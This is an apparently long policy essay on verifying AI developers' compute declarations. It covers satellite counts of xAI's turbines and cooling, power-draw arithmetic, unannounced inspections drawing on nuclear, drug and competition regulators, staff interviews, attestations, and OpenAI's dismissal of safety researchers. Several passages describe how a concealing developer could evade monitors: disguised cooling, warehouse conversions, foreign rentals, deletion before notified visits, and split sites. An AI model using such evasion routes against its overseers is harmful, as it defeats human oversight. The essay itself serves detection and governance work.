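xAI began installing gas turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 to generate its own electricity. Residents noticed them. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit group of lawyers, asked the county health department for any permits covering the site, and the department found none. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines.

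On 9 April the law center arranged a flight over the site, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, then said xAI had told him it was running only 15. Ordinary photographs couldn't show how many were running, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. Later that month the law center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat, according to the law center's account, *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*.

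xAI's public reply concerned the law and not the number. "The temporary power generation units are operating in compliance with all applicable laws," the company said in June, as reported by Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. Officials said that an exemption let temporary turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. The law center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway.

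The local chamber of commerce gave a more sympathetic account in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. It said the site was now receiving 150 MW from the grid, and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation opened in the autumn.

On 17 June the Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue xAI. A satellite image from 1 July still showed at least 24 turbines, according to a press release from the law center (2025). The county approved the permit for 15 the next day. xAI eventually removed 20 and kept the permitted 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports. The law center appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the case as moot. In January 2026 the EPA said that even temporary turbines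 need permits, according to the law center's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

By then the company was doing the same thing a few miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it had put turbines on trailers to power Colossus 2. Neighbours had complained about the noise in November 2025. Cleanview, a data company, counted about 59 turbines there in satellite images from mid-May 2026. By October the NAACP's lawsuit concerned 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

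The Mississippi regulator accepted that these turbines were mobile and needed no permit. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that on 30 October a federal judge rejected the company's exemption argument and let the suit continue. She has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law. In November the state's permit board upheld a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines, and the company has reportedly agreed to remove the 69 temporary ones over the next year.

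The law center was campaigning against xAI, so it had a motive to overcount the turbines. Its evidence is still strong, because anyone can count the individual turbines in the images, and xAI did not dispute the number in its June statement. The mayor repeated the company's figure, apparently without checking it.

The Memphis case shows that a small group with no right of entry can test a developer's claim about its power supply within weeks. Nobody there was looking for a hidden AI model, though, and the turbines don't show what the chips were doing. The second flight mattered most because it distinguished installed equipment from working equipment, which is also the main difficulty with counting chips. It took place only days after the mayor's statement, and with more warning a company could have turned some of the turbines off.

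### Estimating capacity from images

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has large cooling units outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Free satellite images show cleared land and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

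Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

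Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × 1.74)

IT power is the power the computers use, excluding cooling and lighting. The general factor of 1.74 covers the other parts of a server and the equipment around it, and Epoch AI uses more specific values for Nvidia's servers. With the general factor, a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 chips rated at one kilowatt (kW) each.

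At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed almost exactly the same capacity. In other cases where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range probably makes the estimates look more accurate than they are, because Epoch AI adjusted its estimation model to fit the same reference data. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

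Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Colossus 2 gives the best comparison with a developer's own claims. xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers outside it, which could cool about 200 MW, or roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips (*xAI's Colossus 2*). In January 2026, Musk suggested that the site had reached a gigawatt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling, which even in winter was too little to run the 550,000 chips the company had advertised, and expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

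In June Epoch AI used SpaceX's registration statement to estimate at least 830 MW of server power. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW. The three figures are close, but Epoch AI had read the filing, so this wasn't a blind test. In January it had forecast a gigawatt by May, but its August estimate was still only 946 MW.

In this case the company had overstated its capacity. A developer hiding a project would understate it. The same method would apply, but the developer would have a reason to disguise the cooling equipment.

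### A developer with 70 megawatts to explain

Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Suppose another developer declares 100,000 such chips. They should need 150 MW, but the developer's sites draw 220 MW. The extra 70 MW could power about 47,000 more chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten weeks.

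The overseer should go through the innocent explanations first.

| Innocent explanation | Effect on the gap of 47,000 chips | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| The 220 MW includes cooling that the 1.5 kW leaves out | Could fall to about 13,000 | Separate meter readings for the computers and the whole site |
| The chips are newer and use about 1.8 kW each | Could fall to about 21,000 | Chip models, serial numbers and delivery notes |
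| Another company rents part of a site | Could disappear | The contract, and confirmation from the tenant |
| The developer installed more chips after the declaration date | Could disappear | Delivery and switch-on dates, and a corrected declaration |
| Batteries were charging or engineers were testing equipment | Could explain a brief peak, but not a high monthly average | Hourly readings for at least a month |
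| The site also runs ordinary servers and storage | Probably a small reduction | A list of equipment with its power use |

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025, or about 1.4 kW per chip before cooling. Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.4 to estimate total site power, which gives just over 1.9 kW per chip. At that rate, 220 MW would run about 113,000 chips. Cooling and newer chips together could explain the entire gap.

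The accuracy of the power figure matters as much. The calculation assumes that the overseer has a meter reading. If the 220 MW were instead estimated from images and could be off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be as low as 157 MW, enough for only 105,000 chips. The overseer would then have grounds to ask for the meter readings, but not to accuse the developer of anything.

A power draw of 150 MW, as expected, doesn't prove that the declaration is complete, because chips use less than their rated power when lightly loaded. If the developer had 147,000 chips running at about two-thirds of full power, the site would also draw 150 MW.

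### How small a site could escape notice

Epoch AI says that larger data centres are more likely to come to public attention and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity, but it doesn't give a minimum size that it can detect. At 1.5 kW per chip, a 100 MW site could run about 67,000 chips and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Spread over a year, the same run would need only about 9,000 chips and 14 MW. So sites that escape public notice could be large enough to train a model that California's law covers.

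A data centre's design, as well as its size, affects how easily satellite images reveal it. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat. Converting a warehouse also avoids the land clearing that analysts look for. At Colossus 2, xAI installed 200 MW of cooling within six months of buying a warehouse, so an overseer who checked images once a year could miss the whole conversion.

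Analysts with a list of suspected sites can look much more closely than analysts searching a whole country. An unusual application for electricity, or a tip about a town or building, could therefore reveal a site that routine searches had missed.

Rented capacity abroad is the hardest to detect. Larkfield, the invented developer, rented 5,000 chips in Norway, which would need about 7.5 MW and probably sit in a building shared with other customers. A satellite image would show a data centre that is already publicly known, the permits would list its operator, and the manufacturer's records would show that the operator bought the chips. Only the operator's customer records would link the chips to Larkfield, and an American regulator may have no power to demand those records.

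The regulator does have power over Larkfield, and it could require every large developer to sign a standing consent letting any cloud provider, in any country, disclose the developer's account to the regulator. It could then send the same question to all the major providers, including those the developer says it has never used. A developer that rented through an unconnected company would still go undetected unless the provider had checked who was really paying.

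Even a complete set of answers from these records would show only how much computing capacity the developer had and where. The same 5,000 chips could be serving a declared chatbot or training an undeclared model, and the electricity bill could be the same either way.

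## Visiting without notice

An inspector inside a developer's offices or data centre can look at the jobs running on its chips. If the inspector arrives without warning, the company has little time to hide any of them.

When a company exports a job log on request, someone may already have relabelled or deleted entries. It is much harder to alter a list that an inspector copies from a screen ten minutes after arriving. The inspector can also check later records against that copy. If an inspector notes 40 job numbers on 3 March and asks for the month's log in April, all 40 should appear in it with the same labels and start times.

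Surprise doesn't help much if the company still controls what the visitor sees. The state inspector at Theranos never saw the downstairs lab, and staff at Uber's headquarters remotely locked the computers in its Montreal office while investigators were there. Inspectors also need the right to choose which rooms to enter and which files to open.

### How regulators arrive

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors on site permanently and has normally stationed at least two at each nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the operator to give these resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid its staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC reassigns resident inspectors after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. METR's team at Anthropic is the nearest equivalent in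 AI, though it is there by agreement, not by law.

The NRC's resident inspectors work only at plants it has licensed. A power reactor is very hard to hide, so the agency has little need to search for undeclared ones. An AI overseer can't assume that a model would be as hard to hide.

The US drug regulator, the FDA, may enter any American plant that makes drugs, whether or not the plant has registered. But it plans its routine visits from a catalogue that relies heavily on registrations. Some foreign plants are missing from the catalogue, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. For example, a Chinese factory might not realise that it has to register if it sells an ingredient to a German company that ships the finished medicine to the United States. FDA officials believe there are many such plants. Inspectors sometimes find one by checking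 the suppliers of a plant they are visiting.

The FDA has had more success in removing plants that don't belong in the catalogue. Its China office began telephoning newly registered plants in 2018. By 2019, fewer than 10 per cent of the inspections assigned to the office were for plants that turned out not to need inspection, down from about 40 per cent. The calls made the catalogue more accurate, but they couldn't reach plants that had never registered.

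The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety without depending on a register of employers. The law covers most private employers, including those OSHA has never heard of, and complaints and injury reports lead inspectors to many of the sites they visit. Anyone who warns an employer of an inspection without permission can go to prison for up to six months.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA needs a warrant to enter a business if the employer doesn't consent. An inspector had arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and the owner asked whether anyone had complained. When the inspector said no, the firm had come up in the agency's selection process, the owner refused to let him in.

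OSHA can get that warrant by showing specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that it chose the business under a reasonable general plan based on neutral criteria. It doesn't need evidence of a crime. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the employer, so the inspector can still surprise a company that is likely to refuse.

European competition inspectors have broader powers. When the European Commission suspects a company of joining a cartel, its inspectors can enter any of the company's premises, copy files, seal rooms overnight and ask staff to explain documents. They don't need the company to list its offices. With a judge's approval, they can also search other places where they reasonably suspect staff keep business records, including directors' homes.

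Companies that interfere with these raids risk large fines. The Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal on a room, and in 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. But each raid must have a stated subject. In 2015 the EU's highest court annulled two inspection decisions against the railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors, before the first raid, on a suspicion that the first decision didn't cover. The Commission therefore couldn't raid an AI developer just to see whether anything turned up.

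### Iraq, Natanz and places that nobody declared

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors' routine rights covered only the declared material, so they could not ordinarily enter those buildings.

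After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991, a team arrived at a military site near Fallujah and saw trucks leaving with large pieces of enrichment equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors took photographs. In July, Iraq admitted to several enrichment programmes. The inspectors were able to photograph the equipment because intelligence from governments had led them to the site before the Iraqis had time to move it.

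In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors normally have to give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see any other building on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases, which would have helped at Tuwaitha. The IAEA can also ask to take environmental samples at any location it names in the country, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of uranium. The country has to allow this or, if it can't, make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

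Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, was discovered without the help of the Additional Protocol, which Iran had not yet accepted. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility there, and analysts then found it in satellite images. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant close to completion and a much larger one under construction. Iran argued that, under its existing arrangements, it didn't have to declare a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

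The IAEA also wanted samples from a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran refused at first, and had renovated the building by the time it allowed sampling in August 2003. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. A developer that had six months to clean up a computing site could remove the evidence much more thoroughly, because deleted weights leave no comparable residue. Quick access therefore matters more to an AI overseer than to nuclear inspectors.

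### The evidence on advance notice

The FDA's drug inspections allow a rough comparison of visits with and without notice. GAO found in 2019 that the FDA almost never gave American plants advance notice but gave plants abroad up to 12 weeks. In 12 weeks, an AI developer could finish two 33-day training runs and delete whatever it didn't want to show inspectors.

Eban (2019), an investigative journalist, describes what happened when the FDA's India office began inspecting plants with little or no notice in January 2014. The first visit, to a Ranbaxy plant, was planned for a Monday, but an official feared that the date had leaked and moved it to Sunday. The inspectors found dozens of workers backdating forms to have them ready for Monday, along with a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge. On the original date, the inspectors would have seen complete paperwork. At another plant,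 they found perfect records of sterility tests on samples that didn't exist.

Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent under this programme. This is weak evidence of how much surprise adds in general, because nobody assigned the plants at random, and the FDA might also have chosen worse plants or sent stricter inspectors. Eban says the FDA ended the programme in 2015 without explanation, but GAO gives the agency's reasons, including that it had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating the results.

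The FDA began a better designed pilot in India and China in 2022. It compares visits at no more than 72 hours' notice with visits announced at least eight weeks ahead, and aims for about 250 of each. According to GAO, by May 2024 the agency had started 110 short-notice or unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones, and expected the final evaluation to take several more years. Without waiting for the evaluation, the FDA said in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced visits abroad (FDA, 2025). An official later said that the number in India and China rose in fiscal year 2026 (RAPS, *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*).

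The best experiment found no benefit from surprise. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. Every hospital received a date and assumed that the inspectors would come just before it. They did at 11 hospitals, but came about three months early at the other 12. Using the same 113 indicators of good practice, the inspectors found shortcomings in 4.0 per cent of their checks at the surprised hospitals and 3.5 per cent at the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

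Ehlers and colleagues discuss the limits of this result. The inspections didn't affect a hospital's accreditation and nobody published the results, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare for it. Both groups also did well, leaving few failures to find. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer shortcomings at the hospitals inspected without notice to 2.5 points more. The trial therefore rules out the 5-point difference it was designed to detect. It doesn't rule out a relative increase as large as the 60 per cent Eban reports for drug plants, which would add only 2.1 points to a rate of 3.5 per cent.

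The trial is good evidence that unannounced visits add little when an organisation has nothing to hide and little at stake. But a developer hiding a model would have a strong motive to use any advance notice, as did the drug companies that forged records before a visit.

A study of American hospitals shows that people also change what they do once inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during unannounced inspections with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted in an inspection week were less likely to die, especially at major teaching hospitals, according to the conclusion quoted in Credentialing Resource Center's *Heard this week* (2017). An inspector at an AI developer should therefore start with whatever staff can change fastest, such as the jobs running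 on the chips, and check the archives later.

### A one-day visit to an AI developer

The FDA is also testing one-day assessments and had completed about 46 by late April 2026 (FDA, 2026). Most found nothing that needed action, and inspectors stayed longer at some sites where they saw a significant problem. They also record any differences between a plant's registered and actual operations. The FDA doesn't use these visits for riskier or more complex plants. A one-day visit to an AI developer would likewise be a first screening, and inspectors would need the right to return the next morning.

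The schedule below assumes a team of four. Two go to the headquarters of Larkfield, a fictional developer, and two go to its Ohio data centre, arriving at the same time.

| Time | What the inspectors do | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ask staff not to cancel, delete or rename anything, and note the time | Records of cancelled jobs |
| 9:10 | Copy the live job queue, with each job's chips, owner, start time and output folder, then open the five largest jobs and five random ones | Declared training runs |
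| 10:30 | List every model that staff can call, first from a researcher's account and then from an administrator's | Declared models |
| 11:30 | List every stored file large enough to be a complete model, with its hash and who opened it last | Declared checkpoints |
| 13:30 | Copy the lists of people who can open weights or enter restricted rooms, and the past month's badge entries | Declared staff access |
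| 14:30 | Walk through the restricted rooms, pick 20 racks of chips and trace each to the job queue | Declared sites and chips |
| 16:00 | Return to anything unexplained, then give the company a copy of everything recorded | |

A new login created on the morning of a visit would warn the company, so Larkfield would have to keep read-only accounts ready all year. The inspectors would need security vetting before the first visit. They should also book their own travel, because some Indian drug manufacturers learned the FDA's plans from hotel staff.

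Suppose the Ohio queue shows a job labelled "data cleaning" that has held 4,000 chips for nine days. At half speed, those chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the minimum for Larkfield's declaration. The job's output folder contains a new file the size of a complete model for every six hours of the run, which data cleaning wouldn't produce. An exported log would have shown only the job's label, but the inspectors ask an engineer to load the latest file, and it answers questions in fluent English.

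The run began after the period that Larkfield's last declaration covers, so this wouldn't yet be an omission. The inspectors would note the run and check that it appears in the next declaration. Somebody may have copied an old job's settings and forgotten to change the name.

The first ten minutes matter most because staff could cancel the job as soon as the inspectors reached reception. Cancelling it would leave traces, though. The scheduler would normally record that somebody stopped a large job at 9:02, and the site's power use would fall by about 6 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The overseer should treat a long wait in the lobby as a finding, and a law could limit the wait to, say, 15 minutes.

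The visit would be much less useful against a project on separate machines with its own queue and storage. By tracing racks to the main queue, the team could find machines in Ohio that aren't connected to it. If the project runs in a building that Larkfield never mentioned, the team would have to find some sign of it at headquarters, such as a badge for an unfamiliar address.

### How often to visit

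Suppose that an overseer makes r visits a year on random dates, and that a hidden activity lasts for t years. On average, rt visits fall within that time. If each date is independent of the others, the chance that none does is e^(−rt), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−rt)

A training run of 33 days lasts 0.09 of a year. With four visits a year, the chance that at least one falls during the run is 30 per cent, and with twelve it is 66 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the overseer would have to visit about 33 times a year, or every 11 days on average.

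| Hidden activity | Length | Four visits a year | Twelve visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run that makes a variant without safeguards | 6 days | 6% | 18% |
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 33 days | 30% | 66% |
| Staff using an undeclared model | 6 weeks | 37% | 75% |
| Undeclared weights in storage | 1 year | 98% | Over 99% |

These figures hold only if every visit during the activity would reveal it. If inspectors notice it on only half of those visits, the effective number of visits is halved, and twelve a year would have a 42 per cent chance of catching the 33-day run.

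The last row of the table matters most for small variants. Inspectors are unlikely to arrive during a six-day run, but the weights it produces and the permissions to open them may remain for months. A developer could delete the weights after each use, but it could not then use the model again.

Random visits are harder to evade than regular ones. A visit on the first of every month would always fall within a 33-day run, but the developer would know the date and could pause the run and move the files the evening before. With random dates, a visit yesterday doesn't make a visit today any less likely. The overseer could draw a random number every morning to decide whether to visit, with a chance of 12 in 365, for an average of 12 visits a year.

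Regulators with thousands of sites can't visit often enough for this to work. Since 2023, the FDA has inspected 4.5 per cent of the roughly 47,000 foreign manufacturers that supply most of America's imported non-meat food, according to CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026). At that rate, a given manufacturer would have well under a 1 per cent chance of a visit in any 33-day period. AI overseers have a much easier job because there are few frontier developers. Monthly visits to ten of them would take a team of four 120 days a year.

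### Remote clusters and legal limits

An inspector at a data centre can see the hardware, but the people who know what it is running may work in another country. One visit to a company's headquarters can cover many sites if they all take jobs from the same queue. If they don't, the overseer has to divide its visits among them. If a developer has six separately run sites and receives twelve visits a year, each site gets an average of two, and the chance of catching a 33-day run at one of them falls from 66 to about 17 per cent.

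Some of a developer's models may also run on machines it doesn't control. Brundage and colleagues mention custom weights that a developer transfers to a customer's data centre, which inspectors who visit only the developer's own buildings would not see.

Foreign sites also raise legal problems. GAO reported that by May 2024 the FDA had started 94 unannounced or short-notice pilot inspections in India but only 16 in China, where pandemic travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security had slowed the agency. An American regulator has no right to enter the Norwegian building where Larkfield rents chips. A law could forbid large developers to rent computing capacity unless the contract lets the overseer visit. Norway's government might still object to foreign officials inspecting the site, so the overseer might have to ask a Norwegian agency to go instead.

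American regulators would need new powers to visit developers without notice, even within the United States. California's SB 53 doesn't let the state enter a developer's offices. If a future law did, the state would probably still need consent or a warrant under *Marshall v. Barlow's*. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for closely regulated businesses, but in 2015 it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. AI developers have no comparable history of regulation. Choosing at random among all large developers would at least resemble the neutral plan that the court in *Barlow's* said could justify a warrant.

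The articles of the EU's AI Act that let the Commission demand documents and evaluate models don't mention entering a building. Authorities that enforce EU product rules can make unannounced inspections, and the Commission has similar powers over some AI systems. It seems unsettled whether the Commission could use those powers for a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

Private assessors can get round most of this by putting visits into their contracts, though the company could refuse to renew. A regulator can attach more serious consequences to refusing a visit. Under US law, the FDA can treat a drug as unfit for sale if the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection, without proving that anything is wrong with the drug. An AI law could similarly treat a declaration as incomplete if the developer turned inspectors away.

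The Additional Protocol also allows a country to protect commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. A developer could hide its training code and the contents of its data under the same rule. It would have less reason to hide the names, sizes and dates of its files, which are most of what the inspectors need.

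## Interviewing staff

Inspectors visiting a developer may find a file the size of a complete model, but its name, size and date don't show who uses it or whether there are others like it. An employee may be able to answer both questions in a few minutes. Staff "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said in a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

### Whom to ask

A developer will usually offer its safety team for interviews, which is used to talking to outsiders and knows the models it has tested. But that team may never have heard of a hidden project. An overseer should also interview staff whose ordinary work involves every large model, even if they don't know what each model is for.

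Cluster operators restart failed jobs, so they notice one that holds thousands of chips for weeks. Storage staff know who requested space for another set of checkpoints. Billing staff know which cloud providers the developer pays. Data-centre managers know which rooms they have been told not to enter, and contractors who install racks or cooling may have worked at a site the developer didn't declare.

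The PCAOB's rules on fraud similarly require financial auditors to question managers, the board's audit committee and internal auditors, and then others they choose, such as junior staff, operating staff outside the finance department and people who handle unusual transactions. Auditors must keep in mind that managers are often in the best position to commit fraud, follow up answers that contradict each other, and not rely on answers alone. An overseer should likewise treat what an employee says as a lead and look for a record that confirms it.

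### Asking every team for the same list

The overseer should interview people one at a time, without their managers, and on the same day if possible so that they can't compare notes. A company lawyer represents the company, so an employee who wants legal help should be free to bring their own lawyer.

Interviewers should begin by asking each team to name every model they have run, stored, tested or paid for since a given date, including any they know only by a codename. Staff should answer from memory before they see the developer's declaration, because people who read a list first tend to agree with it.

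| Name given | On the declaration | Safety team | Cluster operators | Storage staff | Billing staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plover | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Siskin | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Siskin could be an old codename for Heron, so the overseer would ask the storage staff for the file's date and hash. The safety team didn't know about Plover. Larkfield had declared it, so this isn't an omission, but it shows that the company can train a model without that team knowing.

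Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many models both teams missed. Suppose the cluster operators name 12 models and the storage staff name 10, with 8 on both lists. Together they have named 14. The storage staff knew 8 of the operators' 12, or two-thirds. If they know two-thirds of all the company's models, their list of 10 implies a total of 15, so both teams probably missed one. The general formula is

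total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ names on both

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Applied to the models that two teams know about, it assumes that a model known to one team is no more or less likely to be known to the other. That may be roughly true of models people forget, but it is false of a model somebody has deliberately kept from both teams.

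The interviewer should then ask about gaps in the records. Before showing an operator the "data cleaning" label on Larkfield's nine-day job, the interviewer should ask what the largest jobs in Ohio were at the time, so that the operator can't just repeat the label. If two operators give different explanations, both may be honest, since people misremember, but the difference shows which records to check.

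The last question is what the person is not allowed to discuss. An employee can usually answer without revealing the secret, by naming the general subject, who imposed the restriction and who could lift it. Larkfield's declaration states that it withholds nothing, so if three engineers say they can't discuss a particular group's work, the overseer has reason to question the chief executive about that statement.

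The company may work out who said what. If the overseer interviews a single storage engineer and then asks management about Siskin, the source is obvious. The overseer can better protect sources by interviewing everyone in a small team for about the same length of time, and by raising the matter with management only after finding a record that supports it.

### Interviews with officials in the room

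In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private, even outside the country. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported in January 2003 that every scientist his team had asked to interview would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the government's monitoring office. Three agreed to private interviews shortly before his February talks in Baghdad, and he called those interviews informative. By 7 March, ten of the 38 people his team had asked had accepted its terms. Blix told the Council that interviews would be most credible with no third party or tape recorder present.

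The inspectors had the strongest possible legal right to private interviews, but it did little to protect scientists who had to go on living under the government after the inspectors left. An AI engineer is in no such danger but may depend on the company for a salary and unvested shares.

The scientists' reluctance also turned out to be poor evidence of concealment, because American investigators found no stockpiles of the weapons after the invasion. An employee's refusal to be interviewed alone is therefore a reason to look harder at that team's records, but it shouldn't count as a finding by itself.

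### Attestations and the law on false statements

An attestation is a signed formal statement that a fact is true. An attestation for a model list might say, "I know of no model above 10^24 FLOP that is missing from this list, and nobody has asked me to leave one out." Each person should sign only for what they are in a position to know, so the head of storage would sign for stored weights and the chief executive for the company as a whole.

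The legal risk of a false answer depends on who is asking.

| Interviewer | Risk of a knowingly false answer |
|---|---|
| US federal official | Up to five years in prison for the speaker, if the false statement matters to the official's work |
| California, under SB 53 | The state can sue the company over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk |
| European Commission, in a formal request for information | A fine for the company |
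| Auditor of a listed US company's accounts | Federal regulators can act against officers and directors who mislead the auditor |
| Private AI assessor | Usually no specific offence; possibly a breach of contract |

The federal offence of making false statements, in section 1001 of the US criminal code, doesn't require an oath or a signature, so it covers spoken answers in an informal conversation. It generally doesn't punish silence, and people can decline a voluntary interview.

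Volkswagen's staff faced similar choices when California's regulators questioned them in 2015. The company admitted in its guilty plea that one employee told the regulators about the test-detecting software that August, against supervisors' instructions. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped to mislead the regulators, was later sentenced to seven years in prison for his part in the scheme.

Attestations by senior staff could be based on the US rules for company accounts. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed US company have had to certify each quarterly and annual report. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act is wilful. The executives must also certify that they maintain controls that bring important information to their attention. An AI law could copy that requirement, because otherwise a chief executive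 who signed an incomplete list of models could say that nobody had mentioned the missing one.

Even so, a signature may not lead to a conviction. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the 2002 law. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the company's accounting fraud. Scrushy said he hadn't known about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

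An employee who lies to METR or Apollo normally commits no federal offence, because neither is part of the government. That might change if the assessor were working for a federal agency, since courts have sometimes upheld charges over false statements that reached an agency through a private body. Otherwise, an assessor can mainly threaten to publish the discrepancy or end the work, if its contract allows either.

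### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that those investigators had only six days on site. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator described the agents' output as often wrong or missing key details. With so little time, a contact who knew the systems must have been valuable.

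KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each researcher's account. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that the company's only stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

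Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a 9 October note from the company's research leaders, who wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They also wrote that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside group. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

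Both sides could be partly right. If Korbak gave METR something he wasn't authorised to share, both his account of what OpenAI told him and the company's account of the rule he broke are accurate. Whether the dismissal was fair would depend on what he shared, which nobody has published. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believe the researchers because of OpenAI's record. That record is a fair reason for doubt, but it isn't evidence about these three cases.

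According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is an interested party and his account is secondhand, but it is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals, because employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed have a good reason to avoid them all. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

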